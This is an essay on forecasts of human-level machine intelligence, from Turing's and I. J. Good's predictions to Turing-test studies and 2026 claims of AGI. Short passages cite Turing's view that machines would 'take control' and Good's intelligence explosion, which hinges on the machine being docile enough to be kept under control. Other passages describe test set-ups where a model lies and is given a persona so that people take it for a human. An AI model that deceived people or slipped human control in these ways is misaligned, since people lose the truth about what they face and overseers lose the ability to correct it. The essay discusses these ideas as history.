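# Forecasts that human-level machine intelligence is near, from Turing's circle to 2026

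## What a forecast of human-level machine intelligence claims, and how it is scored

A forecast of human-level machine intelligence is a claim about when, or how soon, a machine will be able to do the general intellectual work of a human being. Scientists have made such forecasts since 1950. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine whose inborn intelligence matched a small lizard's. By spending far more, they could probably match a human baby, and a little extra money would get them to the baby Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. Good offered 1978 as the date for "all this", "for what it is worth".

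No such machine existed in 1978, so the guess was wrong, but it is harder to say how wrong. "All this" covers several events, from the infant machine to the explosion in science, and they need not have happened at the same time. Good also gave no probability, so his "guess" might mean the year by which he saw even odds, or just the likeliest single year. Many later forecasts are ambiguous in the same ways, and anyone learning from them has to deal with this before counting how many were right.

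### What the machine has to do

Human-level machine intelligence is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. More precise definitions differ. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, whether or not anyone would pay for them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as a standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI”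 is imminent*, notes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

Surveys of experts have mostly asked about something stricter, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the definition includes cost, a machine that did every task as well as people, at ten times their wages, would be AGI to most readers but not HLMI. Small changes of wording also matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that experts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116.

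In a 1965 paper, Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. This is a much higher bar than AGI. A program with the abilities of an ordinary competent adult would qualify as AGI but fall far short of Good's definition. Many later works repeat Good's wording, including Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study of early forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

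The same system can pass under one definition and fail under another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its framework divides general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychometric tests made for people. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%, against 27% for the older GPT-4, so it was not AGI on this standard. Current models did well on tasks that called for knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. Aguilera Briones tested the contrary claim, that systems of that generation already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against six families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychometric profile, on efficiency in learning new skills, or on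 a graded scale of capabilities did not. The economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing labour, and the sixth family declines to give a yes or no at all. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the tally is an illustration and should not carry much weight as a measurement. Verdicts can differ because some definitions test long-term memory, which disqualifies a system that lacks it, while others use only short tasks, where it hardly matters.

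Forecasters who answer the same question can have different machines in mind. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives an example from a series of interviews with researchers. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that a machine would process information on roughly the same principles as people do. Nils Nilsson substituted his own question, which was when machines could do around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. The interviews gave both men room to explain what they meant, but a brief survey would have recorded their dates as answers to the same question.

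It is fairest to score each forecast against the definition its maker used, if there is one. Counting a chatbot that talks well as success would be too lenient for Good's forecast, and his standard would be too strict for forecasts of AGI.

### A date, a threshold, an arrival

Good's 1962 paragraph gives both a date and a reason to expect runaway progress, which are separate claims. A dated forecast names a year, a range of years, or a probability of arrival by a given year. A tipping-point claim places AI at or near a threshold beyond which progress speeds itself up, and it may not include a date. In 1965 Good named this runaway process, in which machines design better machines that in turn design still better ones, the "intelligence explosion".

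Muehlhauser (2012) lists two distinct propositions: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that, if people create it, vastly superhuman AI will probably follow through an intelligence explosion. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second, for instance because each improvement in design may take more effort than the one before. A program that was excellent at AI research but useless at most other work might also set off a rapid acceleration before AGI existed.

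Alan Turing made a threshold claim of this kind in 1951, when he wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The claim is conditional, so a hundred years without a thinking machine would not disprove it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, classify conditional statements like this as "scenarios", separate from timelines. Even when the condition is met, the claim can't be scored without a definition of running away. In a note to his essay, Good explained "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, but he gave no unit for measuring that speed.

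Some people also say that AGI is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman also hedged. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a press briefing, according to an account reproduced in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). When a reporter there asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard noted that the company's launch materials did not formally claim to have reached AGI.

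A claim that human-level machine intelligence has already arrived, unlike a forecast, can be judged on existing evidence. Outsiders have tested Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from move to move. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that even a full score would not be proof of AGI. The scores are public, but whether Astra qualifies remains open because people disagree about what results would be enough.

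Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had much the same dispute in November 2026, this time over superintelligence. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, which he said he had found with the company's model Claude. Musk took this as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that there was still no car able to drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the proof was still awaiting independent checks on the day of the announcement. Even if the proof is correct, LeCun's point about driving would still stand.

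### Intervals, expiry and the meaning of a date

Once the event is defined, scoring a dated forecast starts with the year it was made and the year it names. The gap between them is the forecast interval, which was 16 years for Good's forecast. A forecast is open until its date passes, and it has no score while it is open. After that date it is expired. Good's expired at the end of 1978. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which Armstrong and Sotala cite as a model of checkable wording, is still open.

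Until a human-level machine exists, the only forecasts that can be proved wrong are those that named too early a year. The expired forecasts will therefore all look too optimistic, however accurate the open ones turn out to be.

Forecasters can mean different things by the year they name. AI Impacts notes that one person may "predict" the year in which human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another gives the year by which it seems almost certain. The first year is a median, with half the forecaster's probability on either side, and the second is close to an upper bound. Some statements are weaker than either. NDTV reports that at a conference in October 2026 Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said superintelligent AI could be just a year to 18 months away. That statement would still be true if no superintelligence had appeared by April 2028. A claim that something is possible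 can hardly be proved wrong, so it deserves little credit if the event does occur.

Researchers who compare many forecasts have to set these differences aside. Armstrong reduced each of 95 forecasts to a single "median" year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down. If a forecast gave a year at 50% likelihood, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. He did not adjust dates for partial or superintelligent AI. Phrases such as "during this century" required judgement, since they can be read as a range or as an end date. In 1965 Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century, which gives 2000 if read as an end date and 1982 if read as a range starting in 1965.

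It also helps to read forecasts in their original context. Muehlhauser did this for the best-known early ones and found that some of them were weaker claims than they seem when quoted.

### Why "more likely than not by 2000" survives 2001

SuperintelligenceRecord, an anonymous online tracker of forecasts, lists Good's 1965 statement as closed and incorrect because the century ended with no machine that matched general human intelligence. No such machine existed by 2000, but the tracker scores the statement as an unqualified prediction, although Good wrote "more probable than not".

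If Good's "more probable than not" meant 60%, he gave a 40% chance that the century would end without the machine. A sceptic who gave the machine only a 10% chance of arriving gave that outcome 90%. The century did end without the machine, which favours the sceptic by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1, and so counts against Good, but fairly lightly. Someone who wrote "by 2000" without qualification and meant 99% gave the same outcome only 1%, so the evidence favours the sceptic over that person by 90 to 1. The machine's absence therefore counts forty times as heavily against the unqualified forecast as against Good's.

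A single hedged forecast is nearly impossible to prove wrong, but a batch of them can be tested. If a forecaster gives 60% to each of ten unrelated events, about six should happen. If those probabilities are right, the chance that none happens is 0.4^10, or roughly one in ten thousand, so that outcome would be strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too high.

Forecasts of machine intelligence are hard to combine into a track record because they are all about the same event. If ten people each give a 60% chance of AGI by 2000, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that all ten are wrong is 40%, the same as for one person. Forecasts for different periods provide more information. Suppose forecasters in 1960, 1980 and 2000 each gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving in the following twenty years. If their odds were sound, there would be only a 6.4% chance that AGI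 arrived in none of the three periods.

Several forecasts by one person show how that person's expectations changed. In 1962 Good guessed 1978. By 1970, Muehlhauser reports, he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years he had pushed the date back by sixteen. A critic who quotes only the first forecast misses that Good changed his mind.

Forecasts by many people show how divided informed opinion was. AI Impacts points out that when predictions differ by a century or so, many of them must be badly wrong, though the whole spread may still be informative. A second opinion adds more when the forecaster formed it independently, but few of the first British forecasters did.

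### Turing, Good, Michie and Newman

Turing, Good, Donald Michie and Max Newman all worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. Newman, the eldest, was a Cambridge mathematician whose lectures had started Turing on the work that led to his 1936 paper on computable numbers, the theoretical basis of the modern computer. At Bletchley, Turing led the work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, with Good as his statistician. Newman ran a separate section that used machines, including the early electronic computer Colossus, to help break enciphered German teleprinter messages. Good moved there in 1943 and worked alongside Michie, who had come to Bletchley almost straight from school. Turing played chess with both younger men and talked with them about how a machine might play chess and learn.

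After the war Newman set up a computing laboratory at the University of Manchester, where Good joined him in 1945 and Turing in 1948. Michie went into genetics first and later led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. The connection among the others continued after Turing died in 1954. Good's essay in his 1962 anthology, *The Scientist Speculates*, opens with Turing's article on whether a computer could think, and Michie was an editorial consultant to the anthology.

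## Turing's own forecasts, 1950 to 1952

Turing (1950) made his best-known forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which the philosophy journal *Mind* published that October. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with the imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person and may lie, while the person tries to help the interrogator.

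In 1950, Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (about 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from human after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

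### What a 70 per cent chance means

Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time means that the machine would have to fool them at least 30 per cent of the time. Some commentators have reversed the figure and written that the machine would have to fool 70 per cent, an error the philosopher Jack Copeland corrects in *The Essential Turing* (2004), his edition of Turing's writings. Interrogators who could not tell the machine from a person would be right 50 per cent of the time by guessing, so Turing's forecast allowed them to do a good deal better than chance.

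The performance Turing forecast also fell well short of human-level intelligence. A five-minute typed conversation is too short for the machine to learn a trade or complete a long piece of work, and the machine can dodge a hard question, as a person might. Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is close to what AGI means now, but he gave no date.

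Turing introduced the game with a version in which a man pretends to be a woman, and he asked whether interrogators would go wrong as often with a machine as they do with the man. He gave no figure for that comparison. The 30 per cent in his forecast was not a pass mark, because a machine could reach it and still fool interrogators less often than the man.

### Where the fifty years came from

Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he spent much of the paper answering objections. His positive case rests largely on an estimate of how much storage a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He inclined to the lower values and supposed that most of the store held visual impressions, with only a very small fraction used for the higher types of thinking. He would be surprised if the imitation game needed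 more than 10^9 digits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The Manchester computer of the day held about 165,000 digits, but Turing thought 10^7 feasible with existing techniques, and he doubted that machines would have to run any faster. He attributed many of the supposed limits of machines to their small storage. He argued that criticizing a machine's behaviour for lacking variety is just a way of saying that the machine cannot store much.

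The remaining task was programming. Turing produced about a thousand digits of programme a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day would write about 22 million digits a year. In fifty years they would write 1.1 billion, roughly the 10^9 he wanted, provided that, as he put it, "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

This arithmetic does not support the date, because the fifty years was one of its inputs. Six hundred people could have written the same number of digits in five years. The estimate does show that people could have done the task if somebody had known what to write. Turing conceded in a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, that nobody knew this. He compared the problem to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, short of paper and with no idea what to put on it.

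Turing wanted a faster method than having sixty people write programs for fifty years. He proposed to programme a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that little would need programming. The education might take about as much work as a human child's. He did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It ought to be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could think of a change to fix it.

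He also thought that a teacher who could only reward and punish would give the machine very little information, no more than the number of rewards and punishments. The machine would need another channel, such as a symbolic language for receiving orders. Turing had already taught one simple child machine a few things, but he said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. In 1952 he described his experiments less hopefully, saying that the machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. When the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson asked whether Turing or the machine was learning, he replied that he supposed they both were.

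Turing never estimated how many child machines an experimenter would have to try, so he had no timetable for the route he preferred, only for the one he hoped to avoid. His figure of fifty years looks like a round-number guess. He called his beliefs conjectures, useful because they suggest lines of research, and said the only satisfactory support for them would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

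### The talks of 1951

Turing restated the forecast in the May 1951 broadcast. He thought it probable that at the end of the century a programmed machine could answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether the answers came from a man or a machine. He imagined something like an oral examination, but with typed questions and answers. The machine would probably need at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester computer. This version has no five-minute limit or percentage, and most people would take "extremely difficult" to mean fooling more than three in ten questioners.

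He was much vaguer about machines that surpass people. The 1950 paper touches on the idea by comparing minds to an atomic pile. The disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away in a pile below a critical size but keeps growing in a larger one. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and offered the analogy only as a "recitation tending to produce belief". Good, who drew on the paper for his own forecasts, later made the runaway process central to his argument. In a lecture of about 1951, which Copeland prints, Turing said that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and should be expected to take control "at some stage". He gave no date for this, but said in the broadcast that if machines ever came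 to outdo human beings in intelligence, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years.

### "At least 100 years"

In January 1952 Turing, Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite discussed on the BBC whether calculating machines could be said to think. Turing described a new version of his test, in which a jury of people who were not experts on machines would question one contestant at a time. The contestant would sometimes be a man, so that the jurors could not just answer "machine" every time. The machine would pass if it fooled a considerable proportion of the jurors. Newman said he would like to be there for the test, but he expected a long wait "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

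A hundred years from 1952 is 2052, half a century later than the date in the 1950 paper. Copeland argues that the two forecasts concern different achievements. He takes the 1952 forecast to mean that it will be at least a century before a machine, with no questions barred, deceives jurors as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. Diane Proudfoot, his colleague at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, agrees. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, she calls it a myth that Turing predicted a machine would pass his test around the beginning of this century.

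They are right about the 1950 paper, where fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is less than passing. Their reading of the 1952 broadcast has weaker support. Neither Turing nor Newman mentioned the man and the woman there, and to "stand any chance" is, taken literally, a lower standard than passing. Turing already let the interrogator raise almost any subject in 1950, so "no questions barred" does not distinguish the two forecasts either, and the difference has to lie in the five minutes and the 30 per cent.

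The talk of May 1951 is even harder to reconcile with the other statements. In it, Turing dropped both of those limits but kept the end of the century as his date. Eight months later he said at least a hundred years. He may have had a more searching interrogation in mind, or he may have become more cautious. The longer estimate was probably not a slip of the tongue, because, as Proudfoot reports, the four men read from prepared scripts, and Turing had revised his more than anyone. My best reading is that fifty years was his guess for a short and lenient test, and a hundred was a sign of how unsure he was about anything harder.

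### What his colleagues thought

Few of the people around Turing shared his confidence. In 1951 the BBC invited Turing and four other computer pioneers to give talks. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Allan Jones, 2004) describes Turing as the exception in a group that repeatedly assured listeners the work was not leading towards "electronic brains". Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematical physicist, said that the machine carries out its instructions blindly and that the programmer has done all the thinking.

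Newman's views were closer to Turing's. In his own 1951 talk he accepted that the behaviour of computers gave "some colour" to comparisons with certain mental processes. In 1952 his main worry was computing time. He said that a programme to play perfect chess by analysing every variation would take an hour or two to write but thousands of millions of years to run. He thought it very unlikely that engineers could ever make machines more than one or two thousand times faster. That forecast was badly wrong. The Manchester machine performed roughly a thousand operations a second, and an ordinary laptop now performs billions. Turing replied to Newman that brains do mental tasks in a reasonable time, so the difficulty might be smaller than it looked.

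Jefferson objected on other grounds. In a 1949 lecture he said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. In 1952 he added that human thought depends on hunger, fatigue, sex and the chemistry of the body, and that a bigger machine would not supply them. He also made an early argument from past forecasts, including some as long as Turing's fifty years. Since the time of Descartes, he said, people had claimed that an artificial replica of man was only a few years off, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50".

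The computer scientist Christopher Strachey wrote to Turing immediately after hearing the May 1951 talk. According to the catalogue entry for *Strachey's letter to A.M. Turing, 1951*, he discussed the general problems of thinking machines, how they applied to the Manchester computer, and his own draughts programme.

### The forecast after 2000

The fifty years ended in 2000. That January, Dartmouth College in New Hampshire hosted the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs. Copeland reports that the judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. No program there came near 30 per cent. The judges questioned one contestant at a time, which Copeland thinks puts the machine at a disadvantage, because judges determined not to be fooled suspect everybody.

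In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing ten of thirty judges (33 per cent) at an event in London that it was human. Two fewer would have put it below the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and its ignorance. Proudfoot accepts that Turing's rules permit such tricks but denies that the program passed. The organisers had treated Turing's forecast of 30 per cent as the pass mark of his test. The result is more respectable when measured against the forecast itself, though it comes from one small event and was fourteen years late.

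Much better evidence came from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. In *People Cannot Distinguish GPT-4 from a Human in a Turing Test* (2024), they had each interrogator talk with a single partner for five minutes and then say whether it was a person or a machine. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. They also judged ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, human 22% of the time. Some of them may have expected a modern AI to be more fluent, but the result suggests that Turing's 30% is a low threshold.

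Unlike a two-party test, Turing's game has the interrogator compare a machine with a person. Jones and Bergen used this format in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator held two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then chose which was human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act as a shy young person familiar with internet slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time. They were therefore right only 27% of the time, while Turing had predicted at most 70%. Without the persona, they chose the model 36% of the time and were right 64% of the time. That still satisfies Turing's prediction, but 36% is below the 50% expected if interrogators could not tell the model from a person.

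Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues objected in *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025) that such studies had not followed Turing's instructions. They ran a three-player game with no time limit, and a man-imitates-woman game for comparison. All but one of their participants identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo. That model is older than GPT-4.5, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the contrast suggests that the time limit may matter a good deal. The study is relevant to whether a machine has passed Turing's test but has little bearing on his 1950 forecast, which specified five minutes of questioning.

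On the three-party evidence, Turing's 1950 forecast came true about 25 years late, after about 75 years instead of 50. His 1952 remark set the date too late if "stand any chance" is taken literally, since machines stood a chance after 73 years. On Copeland's stricter reading, the remark has not yet been proved wrong.

Engineers supplied the storage, as Turing predicted, and by 2000 an ordinary home computer had around 10^9 binary digits of working memory. But this was not enough for the programs people eventually built. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that interrogators in the 2025 study chose as the human 56% of the time when it used the persona, has 405 billion parameters. At the usual 16 binary digits each, these take up about 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller program might do as well, so this is an upper limit on his error. The model's storage is also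 in the middle of the range he quoted for the whole brain, and he had expected to need only a small part of the brain's capacity.

Turing's preference for learning over hand-written programmes held up better. GPT-4.5 and Llama acquired their abilities through training, and their makers are largely ignorant of what goes on inside them, as he expected a machine's teacher to be. But the models learned from vastly more text than any child could read, so his hope that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child did not come true.

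The forecast about educated opinion had also not come true by its date. In 2004 Copeland wrote that the debate over the Turing test "still rages", and people who spoke of machines thinking could still expect to be contradicted.

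## I. J. Good's forecasts of an ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1970

Between 1959 and 1970, Good predicted in print four times when a thinking machine would arrive, usually attaching some kind of odds. Turing had given a near date only for a machine that could hold a five-minute conversation.

Good made his first forecast while consulting for IBM, which had asked him to assess the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to tell shapes apart. Good lectured on it at IBM in December 1958, and the company printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He was not much impressed. He wrote that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and he counted the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions. Near the end, he considered how likely artificial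 brains were to work in order to judge how much money they deserved. He guessed that a really useful one would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone managed it in the next hundred years, which he considered "odds on".

Good gave reasons both for and against thinking that an ultraintelligent machine could be built. The human cortex has a vast number of neurons, and evolution had worked on it for so long that making life from chemicals might prove easier than making a brain. But evolution is blind and wasteful, electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and programs that simulated intelligence had already had some limited success. None of these reasons supports a forecast of 20 years over one of 50.

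Counted from June 1959, his range is 1972 to 1989. The condition attached to it matters as much, because "odds on" means only better than even. If Good gave 60% to success within the century, and thought his range had two chances in three of containing the date, his overall probability for 1972 to 1989 was 40%. The range is also very narrow. If his errors followed a bell curve on the multiplying scale he used, only about 5% of the successful cases would fall between 2000 and 2059. Someone who kept to those odds until 2000, and saw no artificial brain, would then have put the chance of one by 2059 at about 6%.

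### How the date moved

The 1962 essay, with its guess of 1978, did not change the forecast. Twenty years from the IBM lecture is also 1978.

Good had become more cautious by the time of his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in April 1963, amended in May 1964 and published in 1965. In it he called the machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, but gave no central year. Earlier in the paper he predicted that what people and computers could do in close partnership "by say 1980" would encourage large grants for further development. This shows that he had given up on 1978, since a machine that still needed grants in 1980 could not have transformed science two years before.

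In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good again expected the machine "within a few decades". The table uses the dates Muehlhauser reports for it.

| Text | What Good expected | Date and strength | Central year | Forecast interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989, if it comes within 100 years | 1979 | 20 years (13 to 30) |
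| Good, 1962 | Machines that set off explosive progress in science | A guess, without a probability | 1978 | 16 years |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | None given | Up to 35 years |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | 1994 | 24 years (14 to 34) |

Between 1959 and 1970, the central year of Good's forecasts moved 15 years later while 11 years passed, so the machine was four years further off in 1970 than it had been in 1959. The two forecast ranges overlap from 1984 to 1989, so Good could have held both without contradicting himself. No such machine was built within either range. The 1959 forecast, however, applies only if an artificial brain appears by 2059, so it will be wrong if one appears by then and void otherwise.

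### From the lizard to Newton

Good's 1962 essay gives his fullest account of how the machine might come about. He doubted that programming alone would be enough. He thought engineers might also have to build networks with a partly random structure, like the brain's, in which a great many parts work at once. People would train such a machine as they train a baby, by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it.

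Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form, so he inferred that most of the design was already present in the lizard. A lizard cannot play draughts, but he attributed this to the size of its brain. The later steps, to the baby and the baby Newton, would then be mostly a matter of scale.

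Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would cost about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), with an uncertainty of 1.0 in the exponent, or a range of $50 million to $5 billion. He based the estimate on the size of the cortex, which he put at ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred dendrites each (branches through which a neuron receives signals). At $500 million, each neuron could cost five cents. Good thought this might be too high, because future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. One fast component can do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn.

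Good cited the neurons to explain the cost but gave no reason for the year 1978. Turing's estimate of storage likewise did not support a particular year.

In the 1965 paper, Good put the cost of simulating every neuron at ten dollars each, or a hundred billion dollars in total, 200 times his estimate of three years earlier. He also allowed for thousands of connections per neuron. To judge whether the expense was worth it, he used C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". Good thought it unlikely that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of one Keynes, or £100 million. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would have justified the money if the machine's value were positive.

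### Which steps held up

Programs were already playing draughts when Good wrote, and later ones played chess and wrote essays while engineers still struggled to build a robot that could, like a lizard, scramble over rough ground and catch its own food. Good may have been right that matching a lizard is the larger part of the problem, but people got a long way without doing it.

Good's estimate of the cost of going from a baby's intelligence to Newton's looks too low. A chess program first beat a human in a tournament game in 1967, and one first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. Going from a modest club player to the best in the world took thirty years and enormously faster machines. Chess is only one game and a poor guide to intelligence as a whole, but Good's argument depends on the gap between ordinary and exceptional ability being small. Good himself became less sure that it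 was. In 1962 he put the extra cost of genius at a small percentage, but by 1965 he expected the step from human intelligence to ultraintelligence to double the cost.

Even Good's firmest forecast about hardware was about twenty years too early. He wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second, a million times the rate of a neuron, by 1980. The Cray-1, one of the fastest machines of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and ordinary processors reached a billion around 2000.

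His ideas about the kind of machine it would be have lasted much better. In a 1996 interview, Good told his former pupil, the statistician David Banks, that he had thought neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. The leading AI systems are now neural networks. Their makers train them by adjusting the strengths of connections, as Good proposed, on chips that do thousands of operations at once. Reward and punishment play a part in that training, though a language model gets most of its ability from predicting text, which Good did not suggest. No one needed the tiny radio transmitters he hoped would connect the artificial neurons.

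Two of his smaller conjectures also turned out to be fairly accurate. In 1959 he guessed that an efficient machine would combine a network with a general-purpose computer, which would handle the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed. Chatbots work roughly this way when they run a program to do a sum or consult a search engine. In 1962 he wrote that people would be able to program a computer in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect mechanical translation became possible. The two abilities arrived within a few years of each other, and the same kind of neural network produced both.

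Good's reasoning left out the time it would take to discover how to connect and train the network. In the 1965 paper he assumed that the network would largely take care of meaning by itself, "provided that the parameters are correctly chosen". Learning how to choose them took decades of research. Small experiments were little help, because a network with too few components can give a misleading idea of what a large one will do. R. A. Fairthorne had warned Good of this privately, and Good printed the warning in a note to the 1962 essay. Good also expected a long apprenticeship, in which "many people have talked big, and others have built small", before design of the machine began, but he did not lengthen his forecast to allow for it.

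### The remark of 1951

When Good wrote about explosive progress in 1962 and 1965, he referred readers to page 107 of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for 1951. His review of a book on calculating machines by Douglas Hartree, one of the BBC's speakers that year, ends on that page. Good (1951) wrote that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to being his superior once it could do its own programming, and that it could then become a "modern oracle".

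Good's claim describes a threshold, but he gave no date for it and did not suggest that progress would speed up afterwards. The reference therefore makes the idea of an intelligence explosion look several years older than it is. Good also argued in the review that if future machines could think for themselves, then machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, given a suitable programme and a supply of random numbers. He was less confident of this a decade later.

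In the IBM report, Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, at a cost of, say, $100 million, people could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would then "clearly" follow. He added that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a critical size. If so, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

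That part of the forecast was wrong. Chess programs, translation programs and chatbots became useful while still far from matching a person's general abilities. The transition has been long, as Good hoped, giving people decades to adapt.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good set out the full argument in the 1965 paper, in a few sentences. It has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
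2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which it surpasses people, so it could design better machines than they can.
3. Those machines would design better ones in turn, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
4. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

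Good was much surer of the explosion than of the date, and the machine's absence in 2000 leaves "unquestionably" untested.

Good first had to answer an economic objection. B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. This reply again relies on the step from baby to Newton, and is no stronger than that step. A better answer to Bowden is that a program, unlike an educated person, can be copied for almost nothing.

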